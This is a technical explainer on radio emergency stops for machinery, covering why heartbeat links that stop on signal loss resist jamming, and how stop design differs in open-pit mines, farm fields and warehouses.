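# Wireless emergency stops under jamming: heartbeat links that stop the machine when the signal is lost

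## Emergency stops, heartbeats and jamming

A wireless emergency stop lets a person stop a machine by radio. The person carries a small unit with a stop button, and a receiver wired into the machine's controls stops the motion when the button is pressed. Cranes, mining vehicles, warehouse trucks and mobile robots use these devices because the person who sees the danger is often far from the buttons on the machine. Distance, a flat battery, a nearby transmitter or a deliberate attacker can interrupt the radio link. In the common safety design, the hand-held unit therefore sends a steady stream of short messages, called the heartbeat, and the machine stops when the messages stop arriving.

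### What an emergency stop does

The international standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function initiated by a single human action to avert or reduce hazards to people, machinery or work in progress. It must work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. The stop then holds until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset must not itself start the machine. Engineers call a stop that outlasts its cause a latched stop. The standard also requires that people be able to decide to press the button without considering the effects. A bystander who sees a sleeve caught in a conveyor should not first have to work out whether stopping will ruin the batch.

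An emergency stop supplements other protection. ISO classes it as a complementary measure that may not replace guards or other safety functions, and the European Union's Machinery Regulation describes emergency stop devices as "a backup to other safeguarding measures". An emergency stop works only if a person notices the danger, reaches the button and presses it in time. *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide from the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, gives the example of a machine part that moves faster than 1 m/s and is less than a second away, which a person in its path cannot escape. An onlooker would hardly have more time to press a button. A light curtain, a row of beams across an opening, trips when a body interrupts a beam, whether or not anybody is watching. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026)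 describes a Siemens test cell where a light curtain and the layout of the workspace provide the main protection and the emergency stop supplements them.

How the machine comes to rest is a separate choice. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a robot maker's manual, lists them:

- Category 0 removes power immediately.
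- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled standstill and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled standstill and leaves the power on.

Category 0 relies least on the equipment, but it does not always give the shortest stop. A motor without power cannot brake, so a heavy vehicle rolls on until friction or a mechanical brake stops it. In category 1 the drive brakes the machine, so the stop depends on the drive for a moment longer. In category 2 the machine keeps its power after it has stopped, and the sensor manufacturer wenglor's *Stop Category* rules this category out for shutdown in the event of danger.

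Category 0 is based on the assumption that a machine needs no power or computation to stay in a safe state, meaning a condition in which the risk is acceptable and remains so. Ding and colleagues call such machines, which include conveyors, fail-passive. The two-legged walking robot in their cell is not fail-passive because it falls over when it loses power.

### From a wire to a radio link

In a wired emergency stop, current flows through a closed contact in the button to the coil of a contactor, an electrically operated switch that powers the motors only while current flows in its coil. Pressing the button opens the contact and stops the current, so the contactor cuts power to the motors. A severed cable or a loose terminal interrupts the same current, so a break, the most common failure, stops the machine without any electronics to detect it. If a crushed cable's cores touch, however,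 they can bridge the open contact, and pressing the button may not stop the machine. Designers guard against this with a second circuit and a comparison between the two.

People give up this property for mobility. In *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop*, Beuster, Cammin and colleagues (2024) describe a portable switch that works across several automation cells. They expect safety devices to matter more as workers leave routine production and intervene only when a machine behaves unexpectedly.

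The obvious design for a radio emergency stop, which transmits only when someone presses the button, fails silently. Until then the machine receives nothing whether the link is working or dead, so a fault comes to light only when someone needs the stop. Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024), in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, report a similar failure in the remote-controlled trash-barrel robots they ran in New York plazas. In early testing, the motor controller kept executing the last message it had received, for example when a robot left radio range just before the stop command arrived. Nothing the operators could do in software helped, because the robot was no longer communicating. The team fixed the problem with a watchdog on the motor controller, a timer that shuts the motors down after one second without a signal.

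A heartbeat link stops the machine when data frames stop arriving, just as a wired emergency stop does when a broken wire interrupts the current. The vocabulary comes largely from IEC 62745, the standard for "cableless" control of machines by radio or infra-red. Its published first edition, CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2017) in the European version, calls the operator's unit the remote station and the unit at the machine the base station, because "transmitter" and "receiver" are misleading when messages run both ways. A frame is one packet of data, typically with an address, a content and an error-detection code. In the draft second edition, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a valid signal is a received frame that passes the receiver's error checks and carries the right address. An active stop results from a stop signal sent by the remote station. A passive stop results from the absence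 of a valid signal at the base station, and IEC's examples of causes are loss of range, battery failure and electromagnetic interference.

The heartbeat is a series of frames sent at regular intervals to show that the sender and the link are alive. The timeout, or watchdog time, is the longest silence allowed before the base station stops the machine. It is one second in the trash-barrel robots, but typically under 30 ms in the hand-held factory control panels that *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (2018) describes.

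A tracked rescue robot built at the Technical University of Darmstadt falls between these values. Its remote stop, described in *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), sends a frame with its state every 50 ms, and the robot stops after 300 ms without data. Suppose the robot is driving at its top speed of 1.5 m/s when a jammer comes on, and the operator presses the button shortly afterwards.

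| Time since the last valid frame | What happens | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The last valid frame arrives and the timer restarts | 0 cm |
| 50 ms | The next frame is due but does not get through | 7.5 cm |
| 120 ms | The operator presses the button; the remote station sends stop frames, which do not get through either | 18 cm |
| 300 ms | The timeout expires and the passive stop begins | 45 cm |
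| After 300 ms | The robot brakes to a standstill | 45 cm plus the braking distance |

If jamming blocks the operator's stop command, the robot still stops because it has also lost the heartbeat signal. Before it stops, it can drive for up to 300 ms without a working stop button, which is an accepted risk of the design.

The stop begins at most about one timeout after the operator presses the button, whether an attacker jams continuously, in bursts, or only when a stop frame is in the air. Suppose the operator presses the button at time *p* and the timeout is *T*. Every frame sent after *p* carries the stop command, so the first one to get through causes an active stop. If none gets through, the last frame to restart the timer left the remote station before *p*, so the timer runs out no later than *p* + *T*, give or take the frame's time in transit.

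A heartbeat link prevents a jammer from blocking an emergency stop only if the heartbeat and the state of the button travel in the same frames. If the stop command has its own channel, an attacker can block that channel and leave the heartbeat running. The frames must also be genuine and recent.

### Blocking, forging and delaying

Blocking a link prevents the receiver from decoding the wanted frames. It is called jamming when someone does it deliberately with radio emissions, and interference when another device does it by accident. A base station that receives nothing usable has to respond the same way to jamming, interference and a flat battery in the transmitter.

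In a forging attack, the attacker sends frames that imitate those of the remote station. If the real stop frames do not get through, forged heartbeats can keep the machine running after the operator has pressed the button. The definition of a valid signal does not prevent this, because anyone who knows the format can copy an address and compute an error-detection code. Preventing it requires an authentication code, which only a holder of the secret key can compute. In *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain*, Doebbert, Merli and colleagues (2022) calculated the odds of guessing such a code for a radio protocol that connects sensors and actuators in factories. With a 32-bit code and three attempts, an attacker has at most a 7 in 10 billion chance of guessing correctly. With a 16-bit code, the chance rises to about 1 in 22,000, which misses the benchmark they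 apply of under 1 in 100,000 for repeated attempts within a minute. These figures assume that the key has not leaked.

Delayed frames are genuine but arrive too late. If an attacker or a congested network gradually stretches the delay to ten seconds, the heartbeat stays almost regular while the machine responds to the button's state from ten seconds earlier. Industrial safety protocols have some defences. PROFIsafe, which Ding and colleagues use over a wireless network, combines sequence numbers, a watchdog and an error-detection code. Sequence numbers reveal frames that arrive twice or out of order. A steady delay preserves the order, so detecting it requires a time stamp in the frame or a reply within a set time.

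Blocking requires the least from an attacker, who needs neither a key nor any knowledge of what the frames contain. *On the Impact of Wireless Jamming on the Distributed Secondary Microgrid Control* (2016), a paper on small electricity grids, also treats packet forging as a further capability that allows more sophisticated attacks. The discussion below focuses on blocking and covers forging and delaying only where they limit what a heartbeat can do.

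### Safety and availability

Safety here means that the machine stops when it must. Availability is the share of time the machine is able to work. A nuisance stop, one that no hazard required, reduces availability.

Engineers rate a safety function by its probability of dangerous failure per hour, the chance that it fails in a way that leaves people unprotected. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017) sets out that performance levels (PL a to e) and safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to 3 for machinery) are two scales for this probability. The highest grades, PL e and SIL 3, both require fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours.

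The safety rating counts only dangerous failures. A radio stop that halts its machine forty times a shift for no reason can still hold the highest rating, so a certificate doesn't show whether the machine will get its work done. For the link itself, Doebbert and colleagues cite a probability of one in a billion that their protocol overruns its 5 ms cycle. At 720,000 cycles an hour, that is one overrun in about 58 days of continuous running, a negligible loss for most plants. But the figure applies only with a strong signal and no interference, so it doesn't hold under jamming.

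This section examines the claim that a heartbeat turns an attack on safety into an attack on availability. If a link transmits only when someone presses the stop button, a jammer can block the command and keep a dangerous machine running. A heartbeat link stops the machine when the signal is lost, so jamming can only make the machine stop.

In their survey of attacks, Doebbert and colleagues rate forgery as affecting both safety and availability, but flooding and jamming as affecting only availability, because safety devices commonly enter a safe state when messages fail to arrive. The rating for flooding and jamming is a judgement about a typical device, so it depends on the device behaving this way.

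*Security Implications of 5G Communication in Industrial Systems* (Lenz, Michaelides and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bottle-filling plant whose controllers close the valves and stop the conveyor if sensor readings cease for a set interval. Heavier jamming left the plant halted for more of the time. The researchers had programmed the halt itself, so the simulation's contribution is the link between the amount of jamming and the production time lost. On real hardware, Ding and colleagues found that loss of the radio link brought their humanoid robot to a standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. They do not claim a certified stop, because the robot's own balancing software has to keep it upright.

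That robot shows one limit of the claim. If stopping is itself hazardous, a jammer who can force a stop can still cause harm. Electricity grids show another. In the microgrid study, jamming the messages between distributed controllers could make the grid unstable, and the grid has to keep supplying power even while its controllers can't communicate. The claim therefore holds for machines that have a safe stopped state and enter it when the signal is lost, without needing a command. This covers most industrial machinery but far from everything people control by radio.

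Even where the claim holds, the loss of availability may be serious. Doebbert et al. and Lenz et al. both rank availability as the most important security goal in industrial control, ahead of secrecy and data integrity. An attacker who cannot make a protected machine run over a worker may still be satisfied with keeping a factory idle. Frequent stops also put pressure on the people who run the machine, and if they respond by lengthening the timeout or bypassing the receiver, the jamming has made the machine less safe.

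## Establishing what the radio stop must do in a mine, on a farm and in a warehouse

Before choosing a radio, a designer needs to know what else depends on it. Besides the stop command, a machine's network may carry its driving orders, the positions of other vehicles and the pictures on a supervisor's screen. If the network fails, the operator loses all of these, including the stop button, and people near the machine are protected only by systems that work without radio. Those protections are very different on a haul truck, a driverless tractor and a warehouse truck.

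### Stopping a fleet of mining trucks

Driverless haul trucks carry ore and waste rock along the roads of open-pit mines. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) cites a count of 1,070 such trucks in 2022, 706 of them in Australia. People still drive water carts, graders and light vehicles on the same roads, and mechanics walk up to trucks that have broken down. Controllers supervise the trucks from a control room, sometimes in a distant city, and one told a researcher that each controller looks after about 25 trucks.

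The international standard for these machines is ISO 17757. The current text is the second edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which ISO confirmed in 2024. Its clause on stop systems is nearly the same as in the withdrawn first edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017). Both editions describe an all-stop system and a remote-stop system.

If a mine supervises its machines remotely, the controller must have an all-stop system that can stop all the machines under his or her control. In January 2018 lightning struck a driverless truck on a ramp in Western Australia, and a tyre exploded. A worker nearby saw it, somebody made an emergency call, and the mine stopped every autonomous truck on the site.

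The remote-stop system lets a person in the pit use a mobile device to halt every autonomous machine within a set range, and it must be separate from the all-stop. ISO requires it only where the risk assessment shows a need. It might be needed in a case like one in May 2018, when an autonomous drill rig drove across a line of cones into an area where people were working because its boundary in the control system was wrong. Workers saw it behind a manned drill and called the control room, and the rig stopped about 15 metres away. There was time for the call because drill rigs move slowly, whereas a haul truck at 40 km/h covers 15 metres in less than a second and a half.

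A controller can also fail to notice the danger. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in 2019, a semi-autonomous bulldozer reversed into a manned excavator and kept pushing against it for about 14 seconds, until the dozer lost traction and its control system faulted. The person supervising the dozers was busy with a fault on another one. The excavator's driver could feel the collision at once, and a remote-stop device is meant for people in that position.

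The two editions differ on which machines the all-stop covers. The 2017 definition covers all the autonomous machines in the operating zone, the area where the mine allows them to drive themselves. The French text of the second edition, ISO's *Engins de terrassement et exploitation minière* (2019), covers the machines that the operator supervises. If two controllers share a zone, one controller's all-stop may leave the other's trucks running, and a person on foot can't tell which controller supervises which truck. The remote-stop device avoids this problem because it stops machines according to their distance from the person, or throughout the zone if the designer prefers.

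Both systems bring machines to what ISO calls a halted state, in which all motion has stopped and an operator must act before the machine can move again. This is a latched stop, but the definition does not specify whether the engine is running or the power is on. ISO requires a machine to have enough electrical power to reach the halted state and remain safe, because a sudden loss of power to its electronics can be dangerous.

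### How long a stop command takes to arrive

ISO's brake test measures an autonomous machine's braking performance from the moment its brake subsystem receives the command, so it leaves out the time the command spends in the control room, on the network and in the truck's computers. ISO recommends, in both editions of its standard, that the supplier's documents give the expected and maximum delay before the brakes come on, but a supplier can comply without publishing either figure.

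A radio stop's expected delay can be much shorter than its guaranteed maximum. Suppose a supplier expects half a second but can guarantee only three seconds. A truck at 40 km/h would usually travel about 6 metres before it began to brake, but it could travel 33 metres. A mine that planned its safety distances around the expected delay would make them nearly 28 metres too short for the worst case. Only a heartbeat link has a maximum delay, which is roughly the timeout plus the equipment's processing time.

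Mines have some backing when they ask for these numbers. Under WorkSafe Western Australia's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2025), builders of autonomous systems should supply performance parameters, such as system response, for use in safety plans. The mine should also audit any radios, servers and Wi-Fi equipment it provides itself. A supplier can hardly guarantee a maximum delay over a network someone else built.

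### Why one silent vehicle can halt the others

A haul truck needs the network for more than stop commands. The control system assigns it a lane and a stretch of road ahead, and screens in the manned vehicles show drivers where the truck is about to go. Manned vehicles report their positions, and the system draws an avoidance boundary around each one. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a near miss in which a light vehicle's boundary crossed the lane of an empty truck at an intersection. The truck made a critical stop, and the two vehicles came to rest about 4 metres apart.

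This arrangement depends on every vehicle reporting its position. If a light vehicle stops reporting, the control system has only its last known position, and the area where it might be grows every second. Before long, the only safe assumption is that it could be in front of any truck. According to Cisco (2024), which sells networks to mines, a truck that loses contact with the safety system makes an emergency stop, and if any vehicle's location is missing, every vehicle in the zone may have to shut down.

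An accident in October 2018 supports Cisco's point about how much a mine needs a good network, though Cisco has an interest in stressing it. An autonomous truck had stopped on a ramp, and the mine opened a single lane for other trucks to pass it. A worker climbed into the stopped truck and drove it manually up the ramp. The truck took some time to begin broadcasting its position, so a passing truck received no warning of it, and the two collided. Haight and Burgess-Limerick count this as a collision in which every component worked as intended.

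The network is also hard to maintain. Digging changes the shape of the pit and the paths that radio signals take, so coverage that was good one month may have gaps the next. Researchers who studied four years of truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine found that a loss of network stopped trucks immediately and frequently caused them to leave their lanes. A heartbeat link is meant to stop the truck, but a truck that brakes hard on a wet road can slide, so the stop is safe only if nobody is beside the lane.

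ISO's definitions of the all-stop and the remote stop cover only the active stop, which somebody triggers. A separate clause covers communications. According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick's summary, that clause lists the loss of the remote stop among the risks and requires the system to maintain safe operation through any communications failure. In ISO's terms, a machine can be in a safe state whether it is running or shut down, so a designer could in principle let a truck continue to a parking area after losing the signal. The designer would then have to show that the truck needs no stop command or information about other vehicles on the way, which is difficult on a road shared with manned vehicles.

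### The collision at Christmas Creek

On 11 February 2019 a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine in Western Australia ran into another that was parked, injuring nobody. AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG*, a trade report, says the back corner of the reversing truck hit the parked truck's cab, citing the newspaper *The West Australian*. The report adds that the accident may have followed a dropout in the Wi-Fi between the truck and the control centre. *Not so autonomous*, another trade report, also presents the dropout as a belief and names no source for it.

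In a statement that Burton reported for Reuters, Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said the collision "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system". The company also said its driverless trucks had travelled more than 24.7 million kilometres safely since 2012. The state's mines department began an investigation, but its public summary of the incident is a single sentence that gives no cause.

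Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a longer press account, which says the truck stopped when it lost communications. In the account, when the Wi-Fi came back, the truck's laser sensor detected the parked truck behind it and it stayed where it was, but then it reversed anyway. They conclude that there was clearly some kind of error involving the Wi-Fi link. They are probably right, though the company never confirmed the press account they rely on. Their conclusion doesn't contradict Gaines if by "the autonomous system" she meant the truck and its software, not the network.

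If the longer account is accurate, the loss of signal stopped the truck and the trouble began only after the signal returned, so a better response to jamming would not have prevented it.

### What protects people in a mine without radio

WorkSafe Western Australia says the controls at an autonomous mine should provide at least the level of safety people could reasonably expect from a manned operation, even when the system has lost communications. Its code advises mines to separate the autonomous fleet from manned vehicles where possible, provide several layers of protection, and design systems that shut down to a safe condition when parts fail. Separate roads and physical barriers are the most dependable of these measures because they still work when all radio links fail.

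The truck's own sensors also work without the network, but the protection they offer is limited. At Jimblebar in August 2014 a truck turned across the path of a manned water cart. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. People in the industry also told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that the trucks' object detection is not effective in reverse, and the Christmas Creek truck was reversing.

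The overall record of driverless trucks is nevertheless good. Rio Tinto reported about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its manned ones. Most of the autonomous sites are in Australia, so some of the difference may come from the sites and not the trucks. The rates also cover all operating hours together, so a mine can't use them to judge whether it passes the Western Australian test during an outage.

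The requirements for a radio stop are easier to meet in underground mines, where semi-autonomous loaders usually work in sections that the mine closes to people and other equipment. If the radio fails, a loader that rolls on for another second will probably hit only rock. This depends on the closure being reliable, and mines have had incidents in which somebody activated a machine in a closed area while people were at another face inside it.

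### Farms

A field usually has one or two machines, few people and plenty of space, but the network is poor and the person in charge may be kilometres away. ISO 18497 is the standard for this setting. The first edition, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2018), gave design principles for highly automated machines. Its 2024 successor has four parts, covering design principles, systems that protect against obstacles, autonomous operating zones, and verification. The final draft of the first part, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), includes operator presence, start-up and an obstacle protective system among its design principles.

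The 2018 edition distinguishes two kinds of operator who might need to stop a tractor. A local operator uses the onboard controls or a pendant, a wired or wireless hand-held unit that permits only local operation. A remote operator may be in the field, next to it or elsewhere, and works through a supervisory system that provides information about the machine. The standard has separate clauses for pendant control, remote stopping and the communication system.

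A person near the tractor and a remote operator need different radio links. A wireless pendant can talk directly to the tractor over a short distance, so the designer controls both ends and can use a heartbeat with a short timeout. The remote operator depends on a cellular or satellite network run by another company. Cellular coverage in farmland is patchy, and the tractor can lose it behind a hill or a line of trees. Satellites fill many of the gaps but add delay. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 km up, so a stop command takes about a quarter of a second to travel up and back down, before any processing.

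A short timeout on such a network would stop the tractor whenever it drove through a gap in coverage, perhaps several times in every pass across the field. With a timeout of ten seconds, a tractor moving at 10 km/h would travel 28 metres after losing the signal, which may be acceptable in an empty field but is too far when somebody is walking beside the machine.

One option is to make the tractor's response to a lost signal depend on whether anyone is in the field. While a person is there, the tractor runs only as long as it receives the heartbeat from that person's pendant. When the field is empty, the tractor can tolerate longer gaps in the supervisory link, or finish its row and wait. This works only if the farmer can be sure that the field is empty, and few fields have a fence that would keep out a walker or a child. A distant supervisor can't be the main protection either, because someone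 who sees a late picture of the field, or none, will not press the button in time.

The main protection therefore has to be on the tractor. ISO's 2018 edition describes a perception system that senses the surroundings and a guarding system that reacts to avoid contact. John Deere's driverless 8R tractor, announced in 2022, follows this pattern. The farmer starts it from a phone and can then leave the field. The tractor carries six pairs of stereo cameras and stops when its software detects an obstacle. Such a system needs no network, but dust, tall crops and darkness make obstacles harder to detect.

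The 2018 edition also leaves out farmyards, barns and public roads, where a tractor is most likely to meet people. A designer whose stop meets the standard in the field therefore can't assume that it is adequate for the drive back to the shed.

A tractor's satellite positioning is separate from its radio stop link, although both can fail at the same time. If a jammer blocks the positioning receiver, the stop button still works and the heartbeat still arrives, but the tractor can no longer locate the edge of the field. If the stop link fails instead, the tractor can still follow its rows, but nobody can stop it. A watchdog on the stop link would detect only the second failure, so the designer also has to monitor the quality of the position and stop the tractor when the position becomes too uncertain.

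The ISO standard for mining machines gives positioning and communications a chapter each. Its list of positioning failures includes an inaccurate position as well as a missing one. An inaccurate position is harder to deal with because there is no loss of signal to detect. Positioning can also depend on communications. Tractors that steer to within a few centimetres use correction data from a ground station, which often arrives by radio or cellular network, so an outage can degrade the position and cut off the supervisor at the same time.

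### Warehouses

Automated guided vehicles and other driverless trucks in warehouses are slower and lighter than haul trucks and work indoors on flat floors. But they work much closer to people, who walk across their routes all day. Their standard, ISO 3691-4 (current edition 2023), requires a driverless truck to detect people in its path across the full width of the truck and its load, and to stop before its rigid parts touch them. The test objects are an upright cylinder 70 mm wide, like a leg, and one 200 mm wide lying on the floor, like a body. The detection function must reach performance level d, the second highest.

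Most trucks meet this requirement with laser scanners. A scanner sweeps a beam across a flat plane just above the floor and measures how long the light takes to return. The designer programs a protective field ahead of the truck, and if anything enters it, the scanner switches off its safety outputs and the truck brakes. The field must be at least as long as the stopping distance. A truck that travels at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and slows by 1 m/s every second covers 0.3 metres before it starts braking and about 1.1 metres while braking. Its field must therefore be at least 1.4 metres long, plus a margin for measurement error and worn brakes. At 0.3 m/s the same truck stops in about 10 cm, so trucks switch to shorter fields when they slow down to pick up a load.

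Everything from the scanner to the brakes is on the truck, and it works without a person noticing the danger. If a worker with a radio stop sees a colleague step in front of the truck and takes one second to react and press the button, the truck travels 1.5 metres in that time, which is more than its stopping distance under scanner control. The radio stop therefore cannot replace the scanner, however fast the link is.

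A radio stop can help with hazards that the truck's scanner misses. A scanner that looks along a plane near the floor doesn't detect a load about to fall, a raised fork or a person leaning into the route from a platform. It also doesn't help someone the truck has already pinned against a rack from the side. A bystander can recognise all of these and press a button. The truck has its own emergency stop buttons, so the radio stop is useful mainly when walking up to the truck would be slow or dangerous, or when several trucks have to stop at once.

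Loss of the network therefore has milder consequences in a warehouse than in a mine. If the radio carries only transport orders, a truck can finish the stretch of route it has already received and wait at the next junction with its scanners still running. If the radio also carries an emergency stop that the risk assessment relies on, the truck has to stop when the heartbeat ceases. The designer should decide before installation whether the radio will carry such a stop. Treating every radio function as safety-critical will cause many stops that protect nobody. But if none of them is treated that way, the plant may discover that its site-wide stop button only sends a request to the fleet software.

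#### Stopping the whole fleet

That last risk arises with the simpler of the two ways to connect a wall button to thirty trucks. The button is wired to the fleet manager, the program that hands out transport orders, which then sends each truck a stop command over the ordinary Wi-Fi. If the program has crashed or a truck is between two access points, the command doesn't get through and the truck keeps moving.

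The safer way is to wire the button to a safety controller that sends every truck a heartbeat containing the button's state. Each truck then stops whether or not the stop frames reach it. The controller doesn't need to track which trucks got the message, though their replies are useful to the people who have to walk in afterwards. The drawback is that a fault in the safety controller or its transmitter stops all thirty trucks together.

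In ISO 13850, the general standard for emergency stops, a button's span of control is the machinery it stops. The choice of span matters more with a fleet than with a single machine. People who press a button in the loading bay expect the trucks around them to stop. Whether trucks in the next hall should also stop depends on whether trucks cross between the halls and whether anyone could mistake one button's area for another's. Fire alarms need separate treatment because a truck that stops under a fire door keeps the door from closing.

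Smaller mobile robots may soon have their own rules. ISO's working draft *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* covers robots that travel on the ground in workplaces where the public has no access or only restricted access. People near these robots, unlike someone walking through a field, can therefore reasonably be expected to know what the stop buttons do.

### The three settings compared

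The table describes typical arrangements. A particular site can differ from them, and its own risk assessment takes precedence.

| | Open-pit mine | Farm field | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the machine by radio | The controller, with the all-stop; a person in the pit, with a remote-stop device where the risk assessment requires one | A person nearby with a pendant; a distant supervisor | Workers with a portable or wall-mounted button that acts on one truck, an area or the site |
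| Network | Site-wide wireless network whose coverage changes as the pit changes | Direct radio for the pendant; cellular or satellite for the supervisor | Indoor Wi-Fi or a dedicated safety radio |
| Response to loss of signal | The truck stops, and others in the zone may have to stop too | Immediate stop if a person relies on the pendant; a longer tolerance is possible if the field is empty | Stop if the link carries a safety function; otherwise finish the assigned stretch and wait |
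| What still protects people | Separation from manned vehicles, then on-board sensors | On-board obstacle detection and the small number of people in the field | Laser scanners on the truck |
| Main weakness of that protection | Long stopping distances and poor detection in reverse | Open access to the field; dust, crops and darkness | Hazards above or beside the scanner's plane |

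## Making loss of signal cause the stop

In a radio emergency stop, the remote station either sends a signal to stop the machine or sends a signal to keep it running, in which case the machine stops when the signal ends.

### The two designs step by step

If the stop depends on a signal, the remote station transmits only when the operator presses the button. It then sends a stop frame. The base station decodes the frame and switches off its stop output, the circuit through which it stops the machine. This fails if the link is down at that moment.

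The remote station can repeat the stop frame until the base station acknowledges it, and warn the operator if no acknowledgement comes. The operator then knows that the stop has failed, but the machine is still moving. Testing the link every second would reveal a dead link sooner. If the machine also stops whenever a test fails, the system becomes a heartbeat design, in which loss of signal causes the stop.

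With a signal to keep running, the sequence is as follows:

1. Several times a second, the remote station reads its button and sends a frame containing the button's state.
2. The base station checks each frame. If the frame is valid and the button is released, the base station restarts its timer and leaves the stop output on.
3. If a valid frame arrives with the button pressed, the base station switches the stop output off at once. This is an active stop.
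4. If the timer runs out before a valid frame arrives, the base station also switches the stop output off. This is a passive stop.

The table shows what happens when an operator presses the button in four conditions.

| Condition | Signal to stop | Signal to keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The link works | The machine stops when the stop frame arrives | The machine stops when the next frame arrives |
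| The link fades and only some frames get through | The machine stops if a stop frame gets through; otherwise it runs on | The machine stops when a frame gets through or the timeout expires, whichever comes first |
| A jammer blocks every frame | The machine runs on | The machine stops when the timeout expires, and would have done so without the press |
| The remote station's battery dies | The machine runs on | The machine stops when the timeout expires, and would have done so without the press |

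A heartbeat link requires the remote station to transmit all the time, which drains its battery and occupies a radio channel. A weak signal can also stop a machine that endangers nobody. A link that carries only stop commands avoids these needless stops, but it fails without warning, which makes it a worse choice if people rely on it.

### How long blocking can delay a stop

The earlier argument that jamming can delay a stop by at most about one timeout depends on four premises. As before, *p* is the time of the press and *T* is the timeout. *A* is the age of the oldest frame the base station accepts.

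1. The machine runs only while the base station's timer is running, and the timer runs out after *T* unless a frame restarts it.
2. Only genuine frames no older than *A* can restart the timer.
3. Every frame that can restart the timer also contains the state of the button when the remote station built the frame.
4. Once somebody has pressed the button, it stays pressed until somebody resets it.

Every frame built after *p* would stop the machine (premises 3 and 4), so only a frame built before *p* can still restart the timer. Any such frame arrives by *p* + *A* (premise 2), so the timer runs out by *p* + *A* + *T* (premise 1).

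On a direct radio link, *A* can be a few milliseconds, so the limit is practically one timeout. *A* can matter more on a network that stores and forwards frames. If the Darmstadt rescue robot's base station accepted frames up to 200 ms old, a stop could begin 500 ms after the press instead of 300 ms, and at top speed the robot would travel 75 cm in that time instead of 45 cm.

A designer can remove *A* from the sum by counting the timeout from when the remote station built the frame. A frame that arrives 200 ms late then lets the machine run for only 100 ms more, and the stop begins no later than *p* + *T*.

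### Where the premises can fail

#### Signs of life that leave out the button

A designer can break the third premise without noticing by letting the machine accept something other than the button's frames as evidence that the link is working. For example, a Wi-Fi adapter may report that it is connected, a radio module may keep repeating the last frame after the processor that reads the button has frozen, or a gateway partway along the route may send the machine its own heartbeat. Each of these shows only that part of the link is working, so a press of the button might still not reach the machine.

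The remedy is to let only frames that carry the button's state restart the timer, and to have the remote station build each frame from a new reading of the button's contacts. Gateways should pass these frames on without changing or replacing them. The draft second edition of IEC 62745, which IEC circulated for a vote in November 2025, adds a requirement that the remote station stop transmitting if it detects an internal fault that could disable a safety function. A broken button circuit then stops the machine, as a dead battery would.

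#### A short press that leaves no trace

The fourth premise is that the button stays pressed after the operator lets go. Suppose it springs back instead, and the operator taps it for 200 ms while the link is down. If the link recovers before a 300 ms timeout expires, the next frame shows the button as released and the machine keeps running.

A mechanically latching button solves this because it stays down after the press, so every later frame repeats the stop command until one gets through or the timer runs out. European law and ISO 13850 both require emergency stops in general to latch. If a remote station has only a touchscreen or a spring-return button, its electronics must store the press and keep it stored even if the station restarts.

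#### Old frames that count as new

IEC's definition of a valid signal has no age requirement, so a frame can meet it no matter how late it arrives. But a separate cybersecurity clause in the draft grades protection against recording and replaying frames.

Sequence numbers let the base station detect repeated frames but not a steady delay. Changing the remote station's battery can restart the counter from zero, and the base station must then either reject the new frames or accept numbers it has seen before. The remote station can avoid this by storing the counter in permanent memory or by agreeing on a new session key with the base station at start-up.

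Time stamps let the receiver detect late frames directly, provided its clock agrees with the transmitter's. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, several times the timeout of most heartbeat links. A remote station that only transmits therefore cannot rely on time stamps for long unless it gets the time from another source.

A two-way link avoids the need for matching clocks because the base station does all the timing on its own clock. The base station sends a fresh, unpredictable number, and the remote station returns it with the button's state and an authentication code. The base station counts the timeout from when it sent the number. The remote station must have created any reply showing a released button before the press, and the base station must have sent the number in that reply earlier still, so the machine stops no later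 than *p* + *T*. However, both directions now have to work, so interference at either end can stop the machine.

#### A timer inside the machine's ordinary software

Many robots run the heartbeat check as one task in the program that also plans routes and drives the motors. If that program freezes, the check freezes with it, and neither a lost signal nor a stop frame has any effect. The New York trash-barrel robots avoided this by running their watchdog on the motor controller.

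The timer therefore belongs in separate hardware whose output is off by default. The stop output should stay on only while the hardware keeps renewing it, so that a crash or power loss switches it off. Restarting the timer should depend on the result of the frame check, so that no other part of the program can trigger it. If a background routine restarts the timer at regular intervals, the timer detects only whether that routine is running.

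A single timer or relay can still fail, for example if the relay's contacts weld shut. The draft requires every safety function of the radio system to meet at least SIL 1 with a hardware fault tolerance of 1, or PL c in Category 3. Under either option, no single hardware fault may disable the stop. In practice, designers usually provide two channels that monitor each other and can each switch the machine off. The draft requires all safety-related stop outputs to go to the off state when the channels detect a fault.

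#### An automatic stop that somebody can switch off

When a setting disables a heartbeat link's passive stop, the machine stops only if it receives a stop signal, even if the data sheet lists a passive stop. A very long timeout has nearly the same effect. Technicians may change such settings for understandable reasons, such as moving a machine out of a spot with poor reception, and forget to change them back.

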